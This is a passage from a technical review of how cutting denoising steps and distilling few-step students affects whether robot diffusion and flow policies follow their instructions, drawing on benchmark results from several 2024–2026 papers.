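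Their explanation is that the actions depend on the video DreamZero generates alongside them, and after very few steps that video is still mostly noise. Ordinary training gives the video and the actions the same noise level, so the network gets little practice at producing clean actions from a noisy video. The team therefore added a final training stage, called DreamZero-Flash, that draws the two noise levels separately. The action noise level is still drawn uniformly, but the video is on average only one-eighth clean. The share of training examples in which the video is at least seven-eighths noise rises from one in eight to about six in ten.

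With this training, one step reached 74 percent. The standard errors are about 6 points for the four-step result and 10 for each one-step result. The fall from 83 to 52 is therefore 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The recovery from 52 to 74 is only 1.5 standard errors, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. The remaining 9-point gap to the four-step result could be due to chance.

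None of these experiments measures faithfulness to the request separately from skill, and averaging could reduce either. If the policy's likely actions are all grasps of the same object, their average is a slightly bad grasp. If they are split between two objects, the average is a point between them. Measuring how often the policy goes for the requested object at each step count, including the flat parts of the curves, would show which of these happens.

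### Samplers borrowed from image generators

A collapse at low step counts can also come from the sampler's settings. In *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising*, Clemente, Yang and colleagues (2025) left the networks of ordinary diffusion policies unchanged and altered only how the sampler used them. They argue that two habits inherited from image generation cause much of the problem.

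One source of error is clipping. The software rescales robot actions so that their limits are −1 and 1. At each step the sampler estimates the finished action, and the software moves any value outside this range to the nearest limit. Near the start, computing the estimate involves dividing by a number close to zero, so small errors become very large and most of the action's entries end up at exactly −1 or 1. The sampler then mixes noise back into this extreme action and passes the result to the network. But the network was trained only on noisy versions of real actions, most of which lie well inside the range. Its next prediction is therefore worse, and it can take several steps for the sample to resemble the training data again. Across tasks and settings, more clipping went with lower scores.

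The standard sampler (denoising diffusion probabilistic models, or DDPM) adds new random noise after every step. When Clemente and colleagues removed this noise in a face generator built for this sampler, the faces came out with low contrast and bulging eyes. In robot actions, which have far fewer dimensions than images, the added noise mostly causes more clipping.

The team tested this on four tasks for a simulated robot hand: hammering a nail, moving a ball to a goal position, turning a pen to a target angle and opening a door. The table gives each success rate over 100 trials. The standard noise scale is 1.

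| Steps and sampler | Noise scale | Hammer | Ball | Pen | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, standard | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100, standard | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5, standard | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2, standard | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 2, adapted schedule | 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 2, adapted schedule | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
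| 2, adapted schedule and selection | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On three of the four tasks, five standard denoising steps work better than a hundred, because fewer steps mean less clipping and less added noise. Two standard steps fail almost completely, but the same network works well in two steps when the sampler uses better noise levels. These runs start at level 90 out of 100, which skips the least informative part, and set the lowest level to 20. Tests with only the standard sampler would have suggested that this policy needs at least three or four steps.

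The last row shows results with the "genetic" part added. The sampler denoises several candidates at once, estimates how much each one differs from the training data, and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones before the next step. This gains at most 6 points over the adapted schedule with reduced noise. Using eight candidates adds about 8 percent to the running time, since the graphics card can process them together.

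DDIM, the shortcut sampler that the Walker uses, adds no fresh noise, but it did poorly on the hand tasks, scoring 0.38 on the ball task at both 100 and 5 steps. Clemente and colleagues think its larger steps are unreliable early on, when the samples are furthest from the training data. On Robomimic, a set of simpler robot-arm tasks, the choice of sampler hardly mattered. The score on the hardest task there, hanging a tool, went from 0.53 at 100 standard steps to 0.50 at two steps with the adapted schedule, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 trials. The researchers guess, but didn't test, that these policies are limited by how well they use their input rather than by the denoising.

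Only two of the four hand tasks, the ball and the pen, include something like a request, because the robot has to reach a given target. Performance on these two also dropped most when the two-step sampler kept its full noise (0.64 and 0.74, against 0.87 and 0.97). This is consistent with fidelity to a target being more fragile than general competence, but the two tasks may simply be harder, and four tasks are too few to tell.

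Reducing the noise also pushes samples toward the most probable behavior, a possible drawback that success rates on these tasks don't measure. Clemente and colleagues accept it, reasoning that a robot may always choose the same solution as long as it works. That's reasonable when any solution will do. But when the instruction is supposed to select among solutions, the robot may do the wrong thing if the requested behavior isn't the most probable one. In the LIBERO-CF scenes, π0.5 completed the usual task more than four times as often as the requested one, so a less noisy sampler would probably make the wrong behavior more consistent.

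### Parts of a request fail at different step counts

The most detailed evidence on fidelity comes from image generation, where benchmarks score the parts of a prompt separately. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Lumina-DiMOO, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates both images and text, at 128, 8, 4 and 2 steps. The paper also trained a faster student model from it.

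This model represents an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It starts with all of them hidden and permanently fills in some positions at each step. With fewer steps, it has to fill in more positions at once, and it chooses each token independently of the others filled in at that step. Suppose two neighboring tokens should both be red or both be blue, with equal probability. If the model fills them in one after the other, they match. If it fills them in together, half the time it produces one red token and one blue, whereas a flow-matching policy would average the two colors into purple.

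The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for images generated from text prompts. The first two rows come from the OneIG benchmark and the rest from UniGenBench.

| What the benchmark scores | Original, 128 steps | 8 | 4 | 2 | Student, 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 0.817 | 0.725 | 0.531 | 0.310 | 0.801 | 0.803 | 0.680 |
| Text rendering | 0.542 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.259 | 0.221 | 0.028 |
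| Style | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.648 | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.872 |
| Attributes | 0.876 | 0.824 | 0.690 | 0.471 | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.836 |
| Relations | 0.792 | 0.753 | 0.632 | 0.374 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| Logic | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.319 | 0.148 | 0.453 | 0.482 | 0.446 |
| Text rendering | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.024 |

At 8 steps, the original model keeps 89 percent of its alignment score but only 37 percent of its score for rendering requested words. Someone who checked only the alignment score could miss that the model had mostly stopped rendering those words. At 4 steps, the word-rendering score is almost zero, while the style score is still at 91 percent of its full value. The scores for attributes, relations and logic fall by about the same proportion at first, but at 2 steps they keep 54, 47 and 34 percent.

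Taking fewer steps lowers the success rate more for combinations of objects than for single objects. On GenEval, another image benchmark, the success rate for prompts with one object falls from 0.984 at 128 steps to 0.466 at 2 steps. For prompts with two objects, it falls from 0.934 to 0.051. If each object appeared independently at the single-object rate, the two-object rate at 2 steps would be about 0.22, more than four times the actual rate.

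The student recovers much of this loss. At 4 steps it equals or beats the 128-step original on attributes, relations and logic, and it scores 0.803 on alignment against the original's 0.817. Since training can remove most of these losses, they don't follow from the low step count alone. Text rendering remains much worse, at 0.221 against 0.542, and counting also stays behind on GenEval, where the 8-step student scores 0.713 against 0.822. At two steps, the student matches the full original on relations in UniGenBench but scores only 0.485 against 0.825 on positioning objects in GenEval, so a claim that a two-step student has fully recovered would depend on which benchmark its developer chose.

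With the same model, the effect of taking fewer steps also depends on how much the input leaves open. When the model edits an existing image, going from 128 steps to 8 lowers the average score by only 2.6 percent, because the source image already determines most of the result. When it answers multiple-choice questions about images, going from 512 steps to 64 barely changes the score (58.3 to 58.2 on one benchmark). When it writes captions, the same cut lowers its score from 67.2 to 28.4. Across five benchmarks with open-ended answers, including captioning, the share of outputs in which some token appears at least five times in a row rises from 0.6 to 74.4 percent.

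Robot control is closer to editing an image than to generating one from nothing, because the observation determines much of the movement. That's a reason to expect smaller losses than in the table. But the source image doesn't determine the edit itself, and an average score can hide losses there. The score for combining elements from images, one of the nine types of edit, fell from 1.94 to 1.56 on a scale that starts at 1, losing 40 percent of its margin above the minimum. Huang and colleagues also found that a student trained without a correction for overconfidence tended to return the source image unchanged. The robot equivalent would be carrying out the scene's usual task regardless of the request.

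As denoising steps are cut, controllers will probably also fail on requests with several parts that have to fit together before they fail on simple ones. The exact step counts don't carry over to controllers, and the mechanism differs in detail, since most robot policies average where this model picks clashing tokens. For the Walker, a low step count should do less harm to a request for speed alone than to one for speed, torso height and stride length together. Dong and colleagues' score averages over random masks, so it mixes requests for one attribute with requests for several. Splitting the three-step result by the number of attributes requested would test this prediction.

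## Why several steps help, and at which one the request takes effect

Many robot policies succeed about as often with two denoising steps as with ten, but some of these do much worse with one. Pan and colleagues studied what the extra steps contribute, and Ji and colleagues studied at which step the instruction changes the action. Together, their results give some support to the conclusion that dropping steps can't make a policy less faithful to its instructions, but they don't establish it.

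### What a flow policy does that a regression policy doesn't

A common explanation for the success of generative policies is that they can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, where a regression policy would average them. Pan and colleagues tested this on 28 benchmarks. They split the difference between flow-matching and regression policies into three components:

- *Learning a distribution:* a flow policy learns the range of possible actions for each observation, while a regression policy learns one action.
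- *Injecting noise:* the flow policy's network sees randomly noised actions during training.
- *Supervised iteration:* the flow policy computes an action over several passes, and training gives the network a correct answer to aim for at each of them.

Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policy a more modern network than the regression policy. To control for this, the team trained both on the same network, fixing the noise and the noise level at zero to get the regression version. They used three architectures of about 20 million parameters each and, for tasks with language instructions, π0. Flow policies with nine steps beat regression by more than 5 percent on only a few tasks, mainly high-precision ones such as hanging a tool. The choice of architecture affected performance more than the choice between flow and regression.

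The flow policies also rarely learned separate ways of acting. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The team put the robot where going left and going right were equally good, and every sampled path went to the same side. They then compared three ways of choosing an action: starting from zero noise, starting from random noise, and averaging 64 random samples. If the samples were split between left and right, the averaged action would send the robot into the block, and the success rate would collapse.

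| Way of choosing the action | Tool-Hang | Kitchen | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 64 samples | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Zero noise | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Pan and colleagues think the reason is sparse data. Observations have so many dimensions that the demonstrations almost never contain two different actions for nearly the same observation, so the policy can link each variation in the demonstrations to some small detail of the observation. In the simulated kitchen, regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did.

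Another of their checks is less convincing. They replaced the human demonstrations for Tool-Hang with ones from a deterministic policy, which removed any remaining variety. Flow still beat regression, 0.72 to 0.64, so variety can't fully explain its advantage. But its lead had been 20 points with the human demonstrations (0.78 to 0.58) and was only 8 with the new ones, so variety in the data may account for more than half of the original lead.

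Sparse data makes few-step sampling easier, because there is less to average. It can also weaken instruction following, because a policy that chooses its actions from small details of the scene can choose the task from them too, without using the instruction. Pan and colleagues leave open how often separate modes appear in policies trained on many tasks, where instructions matter most.

### A policy with exactly two steps

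To find out which components matter, the team built a *minimal iterative policy*, which injects noise in training and uses supervised iteration but never learns a distribution. On the first pass, the network receives zeros in place of a noisy action and predicts an action, as a regression policy would. On the second, it receives 0.9 times that prediction and predicts again:

$$\hat a_0 = \pi(o,\,0,\,t{=}0), \qquad \hat a = \pi(o,\;0.9\,\hat a_0,\;t{=}0.9)$$

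Training minimizes the squared error of both passes, and the second pass practices on recorded actions with a little noise $z$ mixed in:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\;0.9\,a+0.1\,z,\;0.9)-a\|^2\right]$$

Two further variants each keep only one of those components. "Straight flow" keeps the noise injection, and "residual regression" keeps the supervised iteration. The table gives success rates on Tool-Hang for one architecture, averaged over three seeds and five checkpoints.

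| Policy | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.46 | | | |
| Straight flow | 0.54 | | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Residual regression | 0.31 | 0.33 | | |
| Minimal iterative policy | 0.50 | 0.74 | | |
| Flow | 0.32 | | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Extra steps help only the two policies that combine noise with supervised iteration, probably because noise trains the network to correct imperfect first guesses. Across the benchmarks, the minimal iterative policy roughly matches nine-step flow, so learning a distribution seems to contribute the least.

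A perfect flow network sampled in one step would output the average action, just as a perfect regression network would. But in the table, one-step flow scores 0.32 and regression 0.46, so averaging can't explain why flow does worse, and the flow network's errors probably do. The gap depends on the architecture, since with a different network one-step flow scored 0.62 and regression 0.20.

### Staying close to what experts do

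Going from one step to nine raised the flow policies' success on Tool-Hang from 0.36 to 0.58, from 0.06 to 0.68 and from 0.62 to 0.76 on the three architectures. The extra steps did not make the policies better at predicting the expert's action on held-out demonstrations, where the error changed by at most 0.004.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra steps change the kind of error instead. A robot that makes small mistakes drifts into states unlike those in its training data, and there it matters whether its actions still resemble something an expert would do. They call this property *manifold adherence*. To measure it, they push the robot slightly off course, find the most similar states in the training data, and collect the expert actions from those states as the columns of a matrix $A$. The score is the part of the predicted action $a$ that no combination of those expert actions can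 reproduce:

$$\min_c \|a - A\,c\|_2$$

Flow and the minimal iterative policy have the lowest scores, which means they stay closest to expert behavior. In Push-T, extra steps reroute paths that run straight into the block so that they go around its side. The team has no explanation for why iteration has this effect.

A robot can stay close to expert behavior without following the request. If most of the similar states come from a scene's usual task, the expert actions there are mostly for that task. A robot could then score perfectly on manifold adherence while picking up the wrong object.

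The benchmarks measure task success, and LIBERO-Goal comes closest to testing fidelity to the instruction. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 in each of the three ways and scored 94.6 percent with regression, 95.0 percent with ten-step flow and 95.2 percent with the two-step minimal iterative policy. A policy that ignored the instruction would score about 10 percent, so two steps are enough to use the instruction in a familiar scene. But they never tested a new instruction in a scene where the policy had learned a strong habit, as LIBERO-CF does.

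For a perfect network, the formulas give the outcome of such a test. In the earlier example of the post, where the requested action, passing on the right (+1), has a probability of 0.9, the network's first pass returns 0.8. The second pass receives 0.72, which is far more likely to be a noised +1 than a noised −1, so it returns +1. The robot therefore goes right every time instead of nine times in ten. If habit has pushed the probability of the requested action down to 0.3, however, the first pass returns −0.4 and the second returns −1. The minimal iterative policy would then never follow the request, while a many-step flow policy would still follow it three times in ten.

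### Swapping the instruction partway through

Ji and colleagues looked for the step at which an instruction takes effect in Motus, a world action model that generates eight future video frames and 16 actions for a two-armed robot together in 20 flow-matching steps. Motus takes the instruction as input at every step, so in principle any step could change the outcome.

Their method, known as activation patching, compares two runs that start from the same image and the same noise but have instructions that differ in one word. At chosen steps, they replace what the network reads from its own instruction with what it read in the other run. Then they measure how far the resulting action sequence $x$ has moved from the original result $x_R$ toward the other run's result. If $d$ is the full difference between those two results, the score is

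$$\lambda = \frac{(x-x_R)\cdot d}{d\cdot d}$$

A score of 0 means the result did not move toward the other result, and 1 means it moved all the way. Swapping the instruction at the first step alone gave 0.95. Swapping it at all 19 later steps gave 0.13, and swapping it only from the third step on gave 0.00. In another test, the team replaced only the partly denoised video and actions that the first step passed to the second. This gave 0.96, even though every remaining step used the original instruction.

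The score ignores movement in other directions. If the original result is (0, 0) and the other run's is (1, 0), a patched result of (0.95, 0.3) scores 0.95 despite being well off target. A related experiment by Ji and colleagues shows such a difference. They kept the instruction "Pick up the red cup", changed the saturation of the cups' colors, and transferred the network's internal state early in the first step. The robot then used only its right arm on the same 6 of 16 seeds as in the other run. On three more seeds, the other run moved both arms, but the patched run moved only the left.

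The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one trained version of Motus, and only 6 of the 87 sets of instructions tested had a detectable effect on behavior. All 6 concerned spatial references or which arm to use. With eight seeds per instruction, the test could easily have missed weaker effects. Testing each of the six pairs in two swap directions with three seeds gave 36 cases. The 0.95 and 0.13 come from only four of these. A coarser test on all 36 gave 1.00 for the first three steps together and 0.02 for the rest. So for these six pairs, there is fairly solid evidence that the effect comes early, but only thin evidence that it comes at the very first step. None of this evidence covers instructions that had no measurable effect.

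### Habit and instruction as competing signals

Motus shows when an instruction takes effect, but not why so many instructions have no effect. Jiang and colleagues found that when policies went for the wrong object, simple classifiers could still accurately identify the requested one from the policies' internal values. The policies therefore contained the information but didn't act on it.

Ji and colleagues propose that the robot goes to whichever object is marked by the stronger of two signals in the network's representation of the camera image. The habit signal marks the object the robot usually handles in that scene, and the instruction signal marks the requested one. To measure these signals in OpenWAM, they paired the same image with two instructions, one for object A and one for the habitual object B. For each instruction, they subtracted B's representation from A's. Half the difference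 between the two results is $I$, the part that changes with the instruction, and their average is $U$, the part that doesn't. In one layer, averaged over 36 scenes, $I$ had a length of 3.4 and $U$ had a length of 26.1. This comparison overstates the strength of habit because $U$ also includes differences in how the two objects look.

The team then edited the signals in 132 scenes, without retraining the model. Without the edits, OpenWAM completed the new instruction in 5 scenes. Adding 32 times $I$ to the requested object raised this to 70, and shifting the habit-related component from the usual object to the requested one raised it to 67. Under the original instructions, the edited model still completed at least 131 of the 132 tasks.

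This is good evidence that both signals can steer the robot, but weaker evidence that the robot normally follows the stronger one, because the instruction edit was nearly three times the average length of $U$ in a single scene. Both edits also need a mask showing where the requested object is, so they can't be used as a fix in deployment.

One fix, *linear-decodability supervision*, adds a short round of training (1,024 updates) in which small linear readouts at three layers try to predict which parts of the image belong to the requested object. Their errors also train the policy, which pushes it to mark that object more clearly. The method needs recorded images, alternative instructions and object masks, but no new demonstrations. Engineers discard the readouts afterward, so the policy runs as fast as before. The table gives percentages before and after this training.

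| Model | Faithful success on LIBERO-CF | Grounding rate | Completes usual task instead | Success on ordinary LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1 → 65.1 | 14.4 → 90.3 | 80.9 → 11.4 | 94.0 → 89.2 |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5 → 74.6 | 37.3 → 89.2 | 60.5 → 12.3 | 96.0 → 96.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3 → 29.8 | 32.0 → 59.3 | 48.1 → 28.9 | 89.0 → 88.2 |

These gains come partly from practice on the test scenes, because the extra training used images and object masks from most of LIBERO-CF's tasks. When the team withheld whole scenes from that training, OpenWAM still succeeded in 49.6 percent of trials in those scenes, so much of the improvement carries over. After training, the length of $I$ had roughly quadrupled to 14.1, while $U$'s had fallen only to 22.9.

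In OpenWAM, the representation of the current camera image doesn't depend on the noisy future frames or actions, so the network recomputes the same values at every denoising step. The balance between habit and instruction in that representation is therefore the same with one step as with ten.

### Can a policy drop the later steps safely?

The case for dropping them has two premises and a conclusion:

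1. The instruction affects the action almost entirely at the first denoising step.
2. A faster sampler keeps the first step and removes later ones.
3. Therefore, a faster sampler follows the instruction as well as a slow one.

Premise 1 may hold for Motus but not for policies that generate no video. Suppose two outcomes differ in $n$ numbers, each +1 in one outcome and −1 in the other. After the first of 20 equal steps, the sample is 5 percent outcome and 95 percent noise. A shift of 0.05 is too small to detect in any single number, but averaging over all $n$ divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 numbers, which is plausible for a video, the noise falls to about 0.01 and the outcome is practically settled. With 50 actions of seven numbers each, $n$ is only 350 and the noise is still about 0.05, as large as the shift, so later steps could still change the outcome. Ji and colleagues don't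 offer this explanation, but it fits their finding that in Motus the instruction reaches the actions through the video.

Jiang and colleagues' result seems to count against premise 1 but doesn't settle it. They read out intermediate action predictions from four models under different instructions, and the gap between the predictions generally grew toward the later steps. The later steps may be using the instruction, but a difference created at the first step would also grow as the noise recedes, even if they never used it. Only a swap like the one in Motus can distinguish these explanations, and Jiang and colleagues didn't do one.

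Premise 2 misdescribes what happens when an engineer lowers the step count. The first prediction stays the same, because the network receives the same noise, image and instruction, but the sampler follows that prediction much further. The first of 20 equal steps moves the sample 5 percent of the way to the finished action, the first of two moves it half the way, and a single step moves it all the way. In Motus, the first step moved the sample only slightly toward the instructed action, and 19 more passes turned that small change into a movement. The robot may have needed those passes to carry out the instruction, even though the passes themselves hardly needed the instruction as input.

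Even if both premises held, the conclusion would follow only for requests that choose between clearly different movements, because later steps probably settle the details. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a robot policy, hypothesizes that the noisiest steps set the overall shape of a movement and the rest refine it. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* found that π0.5's predicted velocity keeps nearly the same direction for most of its ten steps and turns most sharply near the end. *RoboPrompt* (2026), a method for steering robot policies with occasional human input, reports that the final steps change the action only slightly. These two findings are compatible, since a sharp turn in a short last step moves the action little.

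*Toward Real-Time VLAs* also retrained π0.5 to use two unequal steps, covering 70 and 30 percent of the path, and tested it on folding T-shirts. Success fell from 29 to 26 of 30 trials compared with a five-step version, and from 23 to 21 of 30 compared with a ten-step version with a different execution method. Either drop could be due to chance. The robot had the same task throughout, so the experiment can't show whether it would have followed a different instruction.

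Whether a small loss of precision counts as a loss of fidelity depends on the request. Fumbling the grasp of the right object doesn't count as one, but if someone asks for the leftmost of three identical cups standing close together, an error of a few centimeters can lead the policy to pick the wrong cup. For the Walker, any error in a requested torso height is a loss of fidelity.

Given the Motus result, a moderately shorter schedule probably preserves broad choices, such as which arm to use. The result gives little reason to expect that a single step would also preserve them, or that a shorter schedule would preserve an exact requested height. Repeating the instruction swap on Motus with two, four and ten steps would show how many steps it needs to produce the requested movement.

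## Training a student to sample in few steps

Step distillation trains a student network to produce in one or a few steps what a slower teacher policy produces in many. The student usually receives the same inputs as the teacher, including the request. Whether it responds to the request as the teacher did depends on what the training compares.

Suppose the robot has to pass a post on the right (+1), and its policy gives that side a probability of 0.9. With enough steps, the sampler takes the lowest tenth of noise draws, those below about −1.28, to −1 and all others to +1. With a single step, the same network takes every draw to 0.8. A student network could instead learn the many-step rule directly, and output −1 below the threshold and +1 above it in one step. It would then pass on the right nine times in ten, so even a perfect student copies the teacher's mistakes. Any errors in distillation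 add to these.

The simplest training method runs the teacher from a noise draw and trains the student with squared error to map that draw to the teacher's action. The pairing is essential because if the teacher's action came from a different draw, the noise would carry no information about it and the student would again learn the average, 0.8. Even with pairing, networks tend to smooth out sharp jumps, so draws near −1.28 would give actions between the two sides.

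### Consistency: every point on a path has the same endpoint

Running the full teacher for every training example is expensive. Consistency training instead uses the fact that every point on one of the teacher's paths leads to the same final action. Let $f_\theta(a_t, t)$ be the student's estimate of that action from a partly denoised one. For two points on the same path, with $s$ slightly later than $t$, the loss is

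$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(a_t, t \mid o, c) - f_{\theta'}(a_s, s \mid o, c)\big\|^2$$

where $\theta'$ is a copy of the student's weights that stays fixed during the update. At the end of the path, $f$ has to return its input unchanged, so the last estimate is always right. The one before it learns to agree with it, and so on back to pure noise.

A student trained to sample in few steps keeps the teacher's mapping from noise to action, and therefore the share of samples that follow the request. Its weakness is accuracy, because *SnapFlow* shows that the error of a long jump is the sum of the small inconsistencies along the path, and a one-step student covers the whole path in a single jump.

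Many methods take a shortcut by training the student on the straight line from a noise draw to a recorded action instead of on the teacher's path. This can also make it harder for the student to keep alternative actions distinct. *SnapFlow* adapts an earlier proof that the shortcut adds a penalty on the student's sensitivity to its noisy input, strongest in the directions where the recorded actions vary. In the example with the post, the student needs this sensitivity to separate draws that lead right from draws that lead left.

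Consistency Policy (Prasad and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to robots. It uses a variant that can also jump to intermediate points, so it can sample in one or three steps.

### Shortcuts: one large step equals two small ones

Shortcut training uses the network's own smaller steps as the target. In the version that *SnapFlow* applies to π0 and π0.5, the current network takes two half-steps, and the student learns the single velocity that covers the same distance. For a jump that starts from a noise draw $z$, the loss is

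$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|F_\theta(z) - \tfrac12(b_1 + b_2)\Big\|^2, \qquad b_1 = b(z, 0),\quad b_2 = b\big(z + \tfrac12 b_1,\ \tfrac12\big)$$

Training also includes jumps that start partway through sampling, and ordinary flow-matching examples that keep the small steps accurate. An extra input specifies how far to jump, so one network can take both small steps and large jumps.

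A perfect student of this kind reproduces the two-step sampler rather than the ten-step one. For the post, two steps ended at 0.96 from a noise draw of 0 but at −0.10, almost straight at the post, from a draw of −2. The student would inherit both results. For policies that work as well in two steps as in ten, this hardly matters. (The original shortcut method, from image generation, learns each jump from two learned jumps of half the size, so its largest jump can in principle match many small steps.)

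### Distribution matching: the same actions overall

OneDP, the method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *One-Step Diffusion Policy*, drops the link between a particular noise draw and a particular action. The student's actions only need to have the same distribution as the teacher's. Training minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_{\text{student}}}\big[\log p_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid o)\big]$$

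Training needs only the direction in which to move the student's action, not the two probabilities, which are impractical to compute. The training code adds noise to the action, and then the teacher and a second network, trained on the student's output, each predict that noise. The difference between their predictions points toward actions that are more probable under the teacher than under the student.

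The average runs over the student's actions, so an action that the student never produces adds nothing. A perfect copy of the teacher scores zero. In the post example, a student that always goes right scores log(1/0.9), or 0.11, and one that always goes left scores 2.30. A student that can't copy both options therefore adds little to its score by dropping the rarer one.

Dropping it improves fidelity when the requested action is the likely one. But suppose habit has pushed the requested action's probability down to 0.3. Always following the habit then scores 0.36, compared with 1.20 for always following the request, and lower is better. Distribution matching could therefore turn a policy that follows this request 30% of the time into one that never does.

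Wang and colleagues compared OneDP with Consistency Policy on Push-T and five versions of Robomimic tasks. Each score is an average over five training runs, each tested from 100 starting positions at the best point in training.

| Policy | Passes through the network | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (the teacher) | 35 | 0.829 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1 | 0.000 |
| Consistency Policy | 3 | 0.712 |
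| Consistency Policy | 1 | 0.672 |
| OneDP | 1 | 0.830 |
| OneDP without noise | 1 | 0.812 |

The student in the last row gets no noise, so it always produces the same action for the same observation, yet it scores within 2 points of the teacher. The ability to produce alternative actions evidently contributes very little to success on these tasks, so the success rate can't show whether a student has kept that ability.

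On a real robot arm, OneDP had an average success rate of 97.5 percent over four tasks, against 89 percent for a ten-step Diffusion Policy. (The paper prints 83, but the four task scores average 89.) OneDP did better partly because it reacts faster. When the experimenters moved a milk carton away from the gripper, OneDP succeeded in all ten trials and Diffusion Policy in eight. The paper's main speedup figure, from 1.5 to 62 decisions per second, is relative to a 100-step Diffusion Policy. OneDP is 4.7 times as fast as the ten-step version run on the robot. None of these policies takes an instruction, so the experiments don't directly measure how faithfully a policy follows one.

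### Adversarial losses

An adversarial loss trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the student's output from real or teacher-made samples, and trains the student to make its output harder to distinguish. This discourages compromises such as 0.8, because no recorded action resembles them. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial losses as a common way to restore variety in image generators, but one that makes training less stable. Consistency Policy left out the adversarial part of the method it builds on, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is why it trains slowly.

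A discriminator helps make the student faithful to the request only if it receives the request together with the action. Otherwise it accepts a smooth motion that picks up the wrong object.

### Matching a whole set of actions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow to One Step*, designed a student to keep the teacher's alternatives. For each observation, the teacher samples $K = 16$ trajectories $\tau_i^*$ in 50 steps each, and the student produces 16 trajectories $\hat\tau_j$ in one step each. The loss compares the two sets:

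$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = \frac1K\sum_{i}\min_j\|\tau_i^* - \hat\tau_j\|^2 + \frac1K\sum_{j}\min_i\|\tau_i^* - \hat\tau_j\|^2$$

The first term grows when one of the teacher's trajectories has no student trajectory close to it, which penalizes the student for dropping alternatives. The second grows when a student trajectory is far from all of the teacher's, which penalizes compromises between alternatives. This is a form of implicit maximum likelihood estimation, which trains a generator on distances between samples without using their probabilities.

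This loss depends on which alternatives appear but very little on how often. Suppose 14 of the teacher's 16 trajectories pass the post on the right, as requested, and 2 pass on the left. A student set with 2 on the right and 14 on the left has a loss of zero. For this one set, the student would minimize its expected loss by going left in about 47 percent of draws. That percentage would fall if training included similar observations for which all 16 teacher samples go right. Still, this loss could undo much of the effect of a request that works by making one option much more likely than another.

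That problem can't arise in the team's own experiments, because the policy gets camera images, depth, a 3D scan and the robot's state, but no instruction. The table gives average success rates on eight tasks from the RLBench simulator, over three runs of 300 episodes.

| Policy | 50 steps (%) | 1 step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 28.5 | 10.4 |
| FlowPolicy | 64.3 | 35.5 |
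| PointFlowMatch | 67.8 | 37.8 |
| Consistency Policy | | 16.3 |
| New teacher and its student | 74.1 | 68.6 |

The student keeps 93 percent of its teacher's success rate and runs 14 times as fast. The paper compares the student's 68.6 percent success rate with Consistency Policy's 16.3 percent, but much of that gap is probably not due to distillation. If Consistency Policy's teacher was a version of Diffusion Policy, as in its original design, Consistency Policy kept 87 percent of its teacher's success rate. The new teacher was much better, partly because of its richer sensor input. The paper also reports no result for the new teacher at one step without distillation, so it's unclear how much distillation helped.

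In another test, success rose from 47.3 percent with one teacher trajectory per observation to 74.1 percent with 16. It isn't clear which model this test describes, because 74.1 is the teacher's score and the student's is 68.6. This uncertainty weakens what would otherwise be good evidence for matching sets.

On a real robot, with 30 trials per task, the student's success rate averaged 70 percent over five tasks, compared with 54 percent for the teacher. The whole gain comes from two tasks with a moving cabinet, where the teacher never succeeded because it was too slow. On the other three tasks, the student averaged 78 percent and the teacher 90 percent.

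Dong, Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. The student went for the wrong target in 12 of 150 trials, and a one-step PointFlowMatch policy did so in 18. Wrong targets made up 27 percent of the student's failures and 12 percent of the PointFlowMatch policy's, because the student had far fewer failures of other kinds. The paper doesn't break down the teacher's failures, so it doesn't show whether distillation made the robot choose wrong targets more often.

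### One-step students that take instructions

World action models and vision-language-action models take a sentence as input. *1Step-WAM* (2026) compares several ways to get one-step actions from three world action models. Its own method freezes the teacher's network and trains a small add-on of 13.4 million parameters to correct the first predicted velocity, so that a single step produces the teacher's action. A filter then keeps only the slowest components of the movement. The table gives average success rates on RoboTwin 2.0.

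| Method | FastWAM (%) | ImageWAM (%) | Kairos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many steps | 91.8 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| One step, no distillation | 68.7 | 35.9 | 58.5 |
| DMD2 (distribution matching) | 82.9 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| *SnapFlow* (shortcut) | 88.7 | 88.1 | 83.7 |
| Flash-WAM (consistency) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
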